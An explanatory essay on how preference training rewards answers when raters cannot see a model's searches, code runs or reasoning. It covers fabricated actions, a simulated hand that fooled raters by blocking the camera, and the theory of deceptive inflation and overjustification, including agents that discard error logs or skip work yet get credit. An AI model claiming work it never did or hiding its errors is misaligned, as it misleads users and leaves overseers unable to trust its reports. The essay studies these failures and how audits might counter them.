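# Reward signals for work that human raters cannot observe

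## What raters see and what stays hidden from them

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments of which of its answers is better. Raters, often paid contractors, supply many of these judgments, and they normally judge the final text that a user would read. That made sense when the answer was nearly all a model produced. Current models search the web, read pages, run programs and reason at length before they answer, and most of this work never appears in the final text. So a rater may reward an answer for the work behind it, or for a sentence that mentions work the model never did, and often cannot tell which from the final text alone.

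### From a choice between answers to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the procedure to turn GPT-3, a plain text predictor, into a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model then wrote several answers to the same prompt (a user's question or instruction), and a contractor ranked them. In the simplest case a rater picks the better of two answers, but the researchers showed between four and nine at a time because ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

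The next step turns these choices into a score. The researchers train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and puts out a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). They fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

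Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Researchers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. To do this, they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one the rater passed over. The raters' choices are noisy. The contractors who labelled the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

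Last, the developer trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes as π. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without that penalty, the policy could move towards odd answers that score well but are unlike any in the reward model's training data. No human needs to read anything at this stage. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that the rewards come from a model trained to imitate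 human judgments, so if the raters make systematic errors, the model learns to imitate those too.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers don't need a separate reward model, because the policy already implies a reward. That reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Developers can substitute this expression for *r* in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the raters' choices, which raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones.

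With or without a reward model, the training data are prompts, answers and raters' choices between those answers. Two answers to a question with the same wording get the same score, whatever the model did before writing them. This mattered little in 2022, because the models that Ouyang and colleagues trained had no search engine and could not run code, so the answer was nearly everything there was to judge. It matters more when a model works for an hour and the answer is only the half-page it writes at the end.

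Human preference is no longer the only source of reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists three kinds of grader in current use: a program that verifies the answer, an AI judge (a language model that scores answers, here against a written list of criteria), and a preference reward model. Preference reward models remain attractive for open-ended tasks, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Users also depend most on the model's own account of how it reached its answer in these tasks.

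A developer can also choose to hide work from a grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reward models used to train DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 on general questions. The helpfulness model judged only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the underlying reasoning, while the harmlessness model judged the reasoning as well. The reason for the restriction is sound, but a helpfulness score based only on the summary cannot depend on whether the summary describes the reasoning correctly.

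### What sources, code and reasoning leave behind

A model's trace is the record of what it did. It consists of the calls the model made to outside tools, the results those tools returned and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote. This record is much better for some kinds of work than for others.

When a model uses OpenAI's web search tool, the software records each search, each page the model opens and each search within a page. Developers can also request the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations in the answer. A rater who reads only the final answer can check whether the cited pages support the claims. But the rater can't tell whether the model opened a cited page or only saw it in the search results, or which pages it read but didn't cite.

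Running code leaves the clearest record of a model's work. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Code execution tool*, the response contains each command the model ran, followed by a separate block with the output, any error messages and a return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded. Someone who reads only the final text can check a result by recomputing a figure or running the program, if the answer includes it, but this doesn't show whether the model ran any code. A language model can write plausible output for a program it hasn't run, and Anthropic tells developers that its models answer some requests without running code.

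Reasoning is the least clear of the three. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often long, before its final text, and the companies mostly keep it private. According to *Reasoning models*, another developer guide, OpenAI gives customers a count of the reasoning tokens (word fragments) and, on request, a summary. In a sample response there, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees. Anthropic also returns a summary in place of the raw chain of thought, and on many models it omits even the summary by default. A reader can still test any argument in the final text, but can't tell from that text whether the argument produced the answer. This is a question of faithfulness, meaning how well written reasoning or a citation reflects what led to the answer.

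### One pair of answers, seen three ways

Suppose a user asks whether rents in a certain city have risen faster than wages over the past ten years, and the model writes two answers. Both correctly give a 38% rise in rents and a 27% rise in wages, and both contain the sentence "I ran the analysis and checked three sources." That sentence is true of answer A, for which the model searched, opened three pages of statistics and ran a short script on the numbers. For answer B, the model did none of this. It had seen the figures in its original training data, and it wrote the sentence because similar sentences tend to accompany such answers.

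Suppose answers A and B have identical wording, including a sentence saying that the figures were checked against three sources, but the checking was done for only one of them. A rater who sees only the final text cannot tell them apart, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts the probability of preferring A at exactly one half, however many raters are added. If raters like the sentence about checking, A and B will both beat a third answer that gives the same figures without it, and by the same margin. The reward is then for the sentence, whether or not the checking took place. This situation is ordinary, since ChatGPT users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the model saw, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) observed in *When Your AIs Deceive You* before building a formal model of such feedback.

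Attaching sources helps more when the software attaches them than when the model does. If the model writes its own links, B can also come with three links, because the addresses of well-known statistics pages appear in training data. The rater opens them, finds the figures and concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that the model checked them. Only a dead link or a page without the figures would reveal that it hadn't. If the software instead lists the pages the model retrieved, the rater can see that B's list is empty. The rater doesn't learn in either case whether the model ran an analysis.

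With the full trace, a rater could tell A from B in seconds. A's trace shows a search, three opened pages, and a command with its output and a return code of 0 before the final text, while B's shows no tool calls. Real traces are harder to check. Lang and colleagues imagine practical cases with logs of thousands of lines, and a rater who has such a log on screen may not have read it. Even a careful reading of A's trace shows only that the model opened three pages, not that it based its answer on them.

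### The robot hand

This problem predates chatbots. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, used preference training on simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the one in which better things happened. They could also mark a tie or click "can't tell". The method worked well. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took raters less than an hour.

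The researchers knew that their raters could judge only what the clips showed. They instructed raters in writing to decide on events "you actually witness in the clip". The standard versions of the robot tasks subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces in the joints. The researchers removed that penalty because a human watching a video can't see torque.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method, describes the best-known example from this work, which does not appear in the paper. A simulated hand was being trained to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it on the raters' screen. A flat picture carries little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The hand could have learned this without any notion of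 an audience, because training made whatever behaviour raters approved more likely, and they approved of an image that two different behaviours could produce.

OpenAI describes the episode in a few sentences and gives no figures, so it illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how often such things happen. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, and random mistakes average out over many comparisons. But a misleading camera angle biases every rater in the same direction, so more comparisons would only have reinforced the reward model's error. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, without changing the raters' task.

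### Feedback on results, on steps and on records

Outcome feedback scores only the final result. For the rents question, a program might compare the two percentages with a table of official figures, and A and B would both get full marks. DeepSeek trained R1 this way on mathematics and code, with rewards for a correct answer and a correct format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons for that choice, including that a machine can check the answers to such tasks, and that when a model scores individual steps, the policy can learn to write steps that look correct but aren't.

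Process feedback scores the steps a model took to reach its result. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a clear example as a baseline. It prompts an AI judge to ignore the final answer and rate only the reasoning, on five levels from "very poor" (2 points) to "excellent" (10 points). The judge should mark down unsupported assumptions and should not reward length. But it receives only the user's question and the model's reasoning. If the reasoning behind answer B included "I have now opened all three pages and they agree", the judge would have no log to show whether the model had opened them.

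Trace-grounded feedback is a kind of process feedback in which the grader gets the log and checks the statements in an answer against the recorded actions and tool results. For example, the grader compares "checked three sources" with the number of pages opened, and "ran the analysis" with the commands and their return codes. This is more reliable than scoring written reasoning because the search engine or code interpreter produces the results, rather than the model. It is least useful when the work was pure reasoning, because there are no tool results to check.

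### Fabricated actions and ordinary mistakes

The false sentence in answer B is a fabricated action, which is a statement that the model did something the trace shows it did not do. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, described running code when it had no tool for running any. A fabricated action differs from an ordinary factual error, and an answer can contain either one without the other. Answer B is right about rents and wages but wrong about what the model did. If the script behind answer A had read the wrong column and reported a 31% rise in wages, A would have contained a factual error but described the work accurately.

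Most early measurements of truthfulness check only the facts a model states about its subject. Ouyang and colleagues defined truthfulness as whether a model's "statements about the world are true". On tasks where the answer should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, their trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Answer B would pass a similar test if it covered only the percentages. An expert rater with a statistical yearbook can catch a wrong wage figure, but knowing about wages doesn't help the rater tell that a script never ran.

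Ouyang and colleagues did not measure honesty because that would mean comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and nobody could observe its beliefs. A fabricated action is easier to establish in this respect, because the model's statement can be checked against the trace without knowing what the model believed or intended. But if a model writes "I double-checked the arithmetic" and the only surviving record of its reasoning is a summary or a token count, nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

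## What theory predicts when feedback rests on partial observation

A rater who can't see whether a model did the work has to guess, and preference training turns the guess into reward. Lang and colleagues analyzed the consequences mathematically. They use tiny examples and represent the rater with a formula, so their results show what kinds of failure to expect but give little evidence of how often they happen.

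### A reward for what the rater believes

The theory starts from everything that happens during a task, written as a sequence of states *s*. For a software agent this includes each command and its effect. Every sequence has a true value *G*(*s*), the return, which is what the rater would give it after seeing all of it. But the rater sees only an observation *o*(*s*), such as a log, and several sequences can produce the same observation. So the rater holds a belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*), a probability for each sequence *s*′ that might lie behind what is on the screen, and scores the observation by averaging over those possibilities:

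$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with this believed return in place of the true one. Ordinary preference training does not account for the rater's guessing. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant that does not affect the choice of policy, and then favours whichever policy has the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues write that average as $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, which measures how good a policy looks to the rater, and the average true return as $J(\pi)$, which measures how good it is. Direct preference optimization has the same problem.

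The rater can err in two directions. The overestimation error is the amount by which a sequence looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with some reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse, because it puts too much effort into correcting the rater's pessimism. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps, but instead spends the full hour on last week's work,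 which leaves the adviser better informed but no time for planning. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything, despite the word "deceptive".

Their central result, Theorem 4.5, covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not among those that look best. Then, compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof takes a few lines. For any sequence, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so averaging over everything a policy does gives

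$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the difference between its apparent and true performance is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so raters must overestimate the trained policy more or underestimate it less. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

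This result sorts the possible failures into two kinds but doesn't predict how large they will be. It also describes a policy that has fully maximised its reward, which real training doesn't produce. Lang and colleagues construct cases where even the best available policy looks better than it is, so a flattering impression doesn't prove that training has gone wrong.

### Hidden errors and unwanted logs

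In the main example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The rater reads only the log. Installing the drivers gives a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with a command suffix that discards error messages. A hidden failure subtracts a further *r*, because people dislike having errors hidden from them.

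After a hidden failure, the log shows that the drivers went in and nothing else, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped there. Let $p_H$ be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. If CUDA installs half the time, *r* is 1 and $p_H$ is one half, the averages are:

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
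| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA, discards errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favors the agent that discards its errors. The penalty is 5 for a visible failure but only $p_H(5 + r)$ for a log that doesn't mention CUDA, where $p_H$ is the rater's probability that such a log hides a failure. The agent therefore gains by hiding errors whenever $p_H$ is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is five sixths here (about 83%). That is a lot of suspicion to expect from a rater who reads logs all day.

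A rater's suspicion can also lead training to the wrong policy. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a reward of 1. A rater with $p_H$ at 0.9 scores the silent log at −4.4 because it looks like a cover-up. Trying CUDA with full logging averages −2.5, so training picks that instead. This is overjustification, in which the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail so that the rater can see what it did. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no value of $p_H$ leads training to the right policy.

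The other example reverses the logging. The agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a numerical library for it. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails, so its absence can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. A verbose setting also logs success, but with extra output the rater doesn't want, which lowers the reward by 1. Counting only rewards after Python is installed, a successful NumPy installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. If NumPy installs half the time, the true expected value is 2 for the default setting, 1.5 for the verbose one and 0 for skipping NumPy.

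The behavior the agent learns depends on how the rater interprets a silent log. If the rater thinks a silent log means success with 90% probability, skipping the installation scores 4.5, the quiet installation 1.75 and the verbose one 1.5, so the agent learns to skip the work and still gets credit for it. At 10%, the scores are 0.5, −0.25 and 1.5, so the agent learns to install with the verbose log. Skipping and the verbose installation score equally at 30%. The quiet installation never scores highest, because skipping leaves the same silent log without any risk of a visible error.

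Lang and colleagues give a small case in which no pattern of choices by the rater leads the policy to the best option. Adapted to hidden work, the case has three options: an honest attempt that usually succeeds but sometimes visibly fails, a fake that always looks like a success, and a visible failure from the outset. If raters prefer what looks like success, the policy learns to fake, because the honest attempt sometimes visibly fails. If they prefer visible failure, the policy learns to fail from the outset. In both cases it passes over the honest attempt, which is the best of the three.

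### If the developer knew what raters believe

An obvious fix is to correct for the raters' beliefs. A developer who knew that raters mistook the robot hand's position for a grasp could treat their approval as approval of grasping, and reward grasping. Lang and colleagues ask how much this correction can achieve if the developer knows *B* exactly and has unlimited comparisons.

Their answer, Theorem 5.2, is that the choices pin down the true return up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. Take any change to the return that averages to zero, under the rater's belief, for every possible observation. Adding it changes no rating, so no amount of data can reveal whether it belongs there. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes that could also arise from adding up rewards state by state:

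$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

Here **B** converts returns into the returns the rater expects after seeing each observation, and **Γ** converts rewards for single states into returns for whole sequences. The kernel of **B** is the set of returns it maps to zero, and the image of **Γ** is the set of returns it can produce.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the raters' choices determine only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function that set a very high value on succeeding with errors discarded, and a correspondingly low one on succeeding with logging on, would fit every choice perfectly and teach the agent to hide its errors. The NumPy example has no ambiguity because only quiet success and no attempt share a log, and the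 ratings of the other logs contain enough information to determine the values of those two outcomes.

Lang and colleagues tested the repair on the four settings above, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary preference training missed the best policy in all four, while training that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three. The repair failed in the CUDA case with even odds because of the ambiguity. They attributed its success in the CUDA case with a one-in-ten chance to luck, since the theory predicts ambiguity there too. So only the successes in the NumPy settings can be credited to the repair, and those tests used exact choice probabilities and a handful of states.

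Lang and colleagues prove that, at least where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's belief cause only small errors in the recovered return. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can write down a probability for every trace that might have led to a half-page answer. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace those probabilities with features, a short list of properties the rater cares about and how strongly each seems to be present. The developer then needs only a model that can represent the rater's real one. They propose building it from a large pretrained model, but they haven't tried it.

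### An agent that reports on its own work

Software writes the logs in both installation examples. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that tell the rater what they did, such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them the savings are growing when they aren't. Fabricated actions fall under this omitted case. The definitions still apply if the agent's statement is treated as part of the state of the world, but none of the worked examples does this.

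In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a human and an assistant who want the same thing but each see only part of the situation. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing for 0. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so the human does nothing. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation, and the average rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals failed installations.

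They also prove that if the assistant can send messages freely, it never needs to obstruct the human's view for the pair to do as well as possible. They warn that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them. The more serious limit here is that the result assumes the assistant and the human share a goal. In preference training, the reward comes from the rater's approval, and a message falsely reporting success can win approval as easily as a true one.

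*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) models an adviser with its own goals that learns what to say by reinforcement, while a decision maker responds as well as possible. If the two want the same thing, the adviser's messages become informative even when they start out uninformative. If their goals differ, behaviour cycles indefinitely, but the messages stay highly informative. This is encouraging, but it relies on a decision maker who keeps adapting, whereas a reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it.

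In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) argues for two theorems about false reports. The first is that training which rewards text without observing behaviour inevitably opens a gap between what a model says it did and what it did. The second is that no reader, human or AI, can detect this gap from the text alone. Both seem too strong. Real work often improves the visible answer, so a text-only reward can still encourage it. Shin's argument about detection relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no analysis of a text can extract more information about the behaviour than the text contains. This limits detection but rules it out only if the texts look the same whether or not the model did the work. A dead link or an impossible figure, for example, can reveal a false claim.

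### What a false claim earns

A small calculation puts the false report back in. Suppose an answer is worth 4 if the model did some checking and says so, −6 if it says so and did not, and 0 if it admits that it did not. A rater who believes the claim with probability *b* gives it a score of

$$4b - 6(1 - b) = 10b - 6$$

The rater gives true and false claims the same score. That score is higher than the admission's whenever *b*, the probability the rater assigns to the claim being true, is above 0.6. Anything that makes the claim more believable raises *b*, including citations, whose effect on raters researchers have measured. At *b* = 0.9, every claim scores 3. In the terms of Lang and colleagues, the rater then overestimates the false claim, worth −6, by 9 and underestimates the true one, worth 4, by 1. A model that switches from admitting to claiming has learned deceptive inflation.

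Raters who cannot observe the work reward a false claim to have done it as much as a true one. If doing the work lowers the policy's reward in training by any amount *c*, the false claim scores higher. This loss can come from a penalty on long traces, a cap on tool calls, or the risk that an honest search finds nothing to report. Work that visibly improves the answer earns some of that reward back, and it scores higher than the false claim if the rater's reward for the improvement exceeds *c*. Checking is unlikely to earn that much, because an answer that was already right reads the same after it is checked.

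Now suppose the developer compares a share *q* of answers with the trace and gives those their true value. The average scores become:

$$\text{real work:}\;\; 10b - 6 + 10q(1-b) \qquad\quad \text{false claim:}\;\; 10b(1-q) - 6$$

Real work now earns 10*q* more than a false claim, whatever the rater believes. It is the better choice if 10*q* exceeds *c*, so when *c* is 2 the developer has to check more than one answer in five. A false claim no longer earns more than an admission once *q* reaches 1 − 0.6/*b*. This threshold is one quarter when *b* is 0.8, one third when *b* is 0.9, and at most 40%, for a rater who believes everything.

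Which threshold matters depends on whether the model can do the work. With *b* at 0.9, a cost of 2 and a quarter of answers checked, real work nets 1.25, a false claim 0.75 and an admission 0, so the model does best by working. If it loses its search tool and can't do the work, the false claim becomes its best option under the same audit. A checking rate high enough to make a model do work it is capable of may therefore be too low to make it admit when it can't do the work. These figures depend on the invented values and assume that, when someone checks the trace, it shows conclusively whether the work was done.

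### Would a rater who knew the model be fooled?

The main objection to this theory is that raters learn. Once they find out that models claim checks they never ran, sensible raters trust such claims less. Lang and colleagues themselves prove that if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly from it, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals *J* for every policy, and the overestimates and underestimates cancel. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can hold well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant obstructs the view. In the calculation above, if 70% of claims are true and the rater knows it, each claim scores 1, which is the average value of a claim.

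However, a rater who is right on average can still give the model the wrong incentive. Each false claim still scores 1, the same as a true claim and more than an admission. If the work takes any effort, training drifts towards false claims and the share of true ones falls. A rater who tracks this fall lowers *b*, and once *b* is below 0.6, an admission scores better than any claim, even a true one. The model ends up doing no work, even though the rater was right on average throughout and work worth 4 was available for effort equivalent to perhaps 2.

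The objection would succeed if training compared whole policies and the rater's belief changed to match each one, because a policy that does the work would then look as good as it is and be selected. But a reward model scores single answers based on beliefs that raters held when they made their choices, and the policy keeps changing afterwards. Emmons and colleagues show that a human can stay calibrated through those changes if they know the starting policy, how the environment works and the rule that updates the policy. No contractor comparing answers knows anything close to that much. Lang and colleagues call even their own simpler assumption unrealistic.

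Raters can also be wrong about what a model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a rater who prefers a path that is best only for an agent that makes no mistakes. If the trained agent makes mistakes, following that preference can be catastrophic. But the safer path is needlessly cautious for an agent that could manage the riskier one.

### Hidden effort in economics

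Economists have studied the same problem, which they call moral hazard, in employment and insurance for decades. An agent chooses how hard to work, and the principal who pays the agent sees only the result, which depends partly on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. Paying by results alone makes the agent bear the bad luck, and a signal of effort helps the principal tell bad luck from idleness. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. With the numbers he chose, the best contract based on running time alone gets half the effort that the principal could get by observing the repairman directly.

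This seems to support checking traces, even a few of them and even badly, when nobody can see the result of the work. Holmström assumes a risk-averse agent, and Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is risk-neutral, as a policy trained to maximise its average score is by construction. But their agent can be left to bear the full consequences of the result, which requires that someone can see it. In the calculation above, nobody sees the 4 or the −6 when scoring an unchecked answer, so the trace provides the missing result as well as evidence of effort. Where a program can verify the result, as in much of mathematics, the argument for monitoring is weaker, unless one also cares whether the model describes its work truthfully.

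Most jobs also have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in 1991, and Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the move from narrow models of pay for performance to models with many tasks. When measured and unmeasured tasks compete for an agent's effort, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Weak incentives can then be better than strong ones, and sometimes a flat wage is best. For a language model, writing the final text is the measured task and checking is the unmeasured one. In preference training, the closest equivalent to weak incentives is a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, though this also limits useful changes.

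Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found cases where a principal is worse off for watching an agent more closely. The agent wants to appear able, and the principal may see the agent's decision, its consequence, or both. In Prat's example, the world is in state 1 or state 0 with equal probability, and the agent must say which. Able and less able agents are equally common. An able agent always recognises state 1 but can only guess in state 0, while a less able agent guesses in both.

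If the principal sees only whether the agent was right, the agent does best by reporting honestly and is right five times in eight. Honest reporting breaks down if the principal also sees the answer. If agents still reported honestly, the principal would judge someone who answered 1 to be able with probability two thirds if the state was 1, and one half if it was 0. Someone who answered 0 would be judged able with probability zero if the state was 1, and one half if it was 0. Answering 1 never looks worse and sometimes looks better, so agents who privately think the state is 0 have reason to answer 1 anyway. In the best remaining outcome for the principal, every agent gives the same answer whatever they think. That answer is right half the time, and the principal learns nothing about who is able.

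The harm comes from judging the agent by how an able agent would be expected to act. Scoring a whole trace for how careful it looks involves this kind of judgment, and it rewards features that suggest careful work whether or not the agent did any. Checking the claim "I opened three pages" against the number of pages opened avoids that judgment. Prat also finds that watching actions becomes safer as the principal sees consequences more reliably, because only the fear of being visibly wrong deters an agent from conforming. For open-ended questions, graders often can't tell whether the answer is right. If they prefer to see three pages opened, the model will open three pages whether or not it uses them.

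## Studies of what raters and AI judges prefer

Training rewards a false claim to have done work if raters are likely enough to believe it, so it matters what makes them believe it. Most of the evidence is about citations, which are easy to count and which readers take as a sign that the model looked something up. Two large analyses of votes reach partly different conclusions about how much citations help. Smaller experiments cover length, jargon, claims of correctness and visible reasoning.

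### Citations that support nothing

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous models with web search. The answers appeared side by side with clickable citations, and the user could vote for either one, call a tie or reject both. The team collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks of spring 2025. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a single fact.

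To check the quality of the citations, the researchers took roughly 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of question and downloaded more than 20,000 web pages. A Gemini model paired each claim in the answers with the page cited for it, then labelled the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. Human experts checked some of the labels.

The researchers then added the three counts to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. A one-unit lead in either kind, on the study's normalised scale, gives an otherwise evenly matched answer a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. By this measure, three links to housing policy pages that never mention rents or wages would help answer B nearly as much as three links to the right statistics.

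There are reasons to discount this finding somewhat. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. Length had a larger coefficient (0.334) than either kind of citation, and they mention no control for length when comparing supporting with irrelevant citations, even though a longer answer has room for more of both. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were also close to relevant. For example, some linked to a page on a related subject, or were attached to a claim that went slightly beyond the source. A voter who accepted one of these was careless, but was not fooled by an obviously bogus link.

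The researchers also tested whether search wins votes when voters cannot see it. On a general chat site, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search, with inline citations switched off. Voters preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties, so search had no measurable advantage in the votes overall. Voters did prefer the version with search on factual lookups, where searching presumably made the answer visibly better.

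### Researchers voting on scientific answers

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied raters with more expertise. Their main data are 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a platform where 102 researchers voted on answers to scientific questions. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller collection with 31 PhD-level annotators. Their regression controls for length and for how much of an answer's content the other answer lacks, and allows for differences between models and fields.

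They separate the number of citations from their diversity, which they measure by entropy:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3, and one that cites a single paper eight times scores 0.

The table gives the SciArena results, including those for four AI judges that saw the same answers. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on that feature grows by one standard deviation. "n.s." means the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

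| Who judged | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

The researchers preferred a wider range of sources, though the interval (0.1 to 3.5 points) barely excludes zero, and they disliked extra citations. The AI judges' preference for diverse sources was three or four times as strong. Three of the four judges also favoured longer answers, which the researchers did not. The fourth, Skywork-Critic, was the only one trained specifically to judge answers. Length did not affect its judgements, but it penalised extra citations far more than the researchers did.

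The ResearchQA annotators showed the same pattern more strongly, at +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number. They also penalised answers by 10.1 points when citations did not match the reference list. This is sensible because a mismatched citation may be invented, and raters can spot the mismatch without opening any sources. None of the AI judges showed a significant penalty for mismatches. These figures are rough because they come from only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models.

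The AI judges could not open the cited papers, so Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists to test which errors changed the scores. Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered an answer's score by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses so that titles linked to the wrong papers lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. Yet swapped addresses do the most harm to a reader who wants to check a claim. Training a policy against such judges would reward a tidy reference list much more than correct links.

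### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Search Arena's coefficients do not separate new sources from repeated ones. Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of more citations at a fixed level of diversity, so the additional citations mostly repeat sources the answer already uses. Their −3.5 therefore largely reflects a dislike of repetition. If citation count and diversity both rise by one standard deviation, the two effects roughly add up to a loss of about 2 points in SciArena and a gain of about 5 in ResearchQA. The ResearchQA gain agrees with Search Arena.

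The two studies also differ in how models got their sources. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same set of retrieved papers, so a longer list of citations was not evidence of a better search, whereas in Search Arena each model did its own searching. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its Search Arena contests when set to retrieve more material, compared with 57.6% at its normal setting, and more retrieval also came with more citations. Raters' apparent preference for citations in Search Arena may therefore be partly due to the search behind them.

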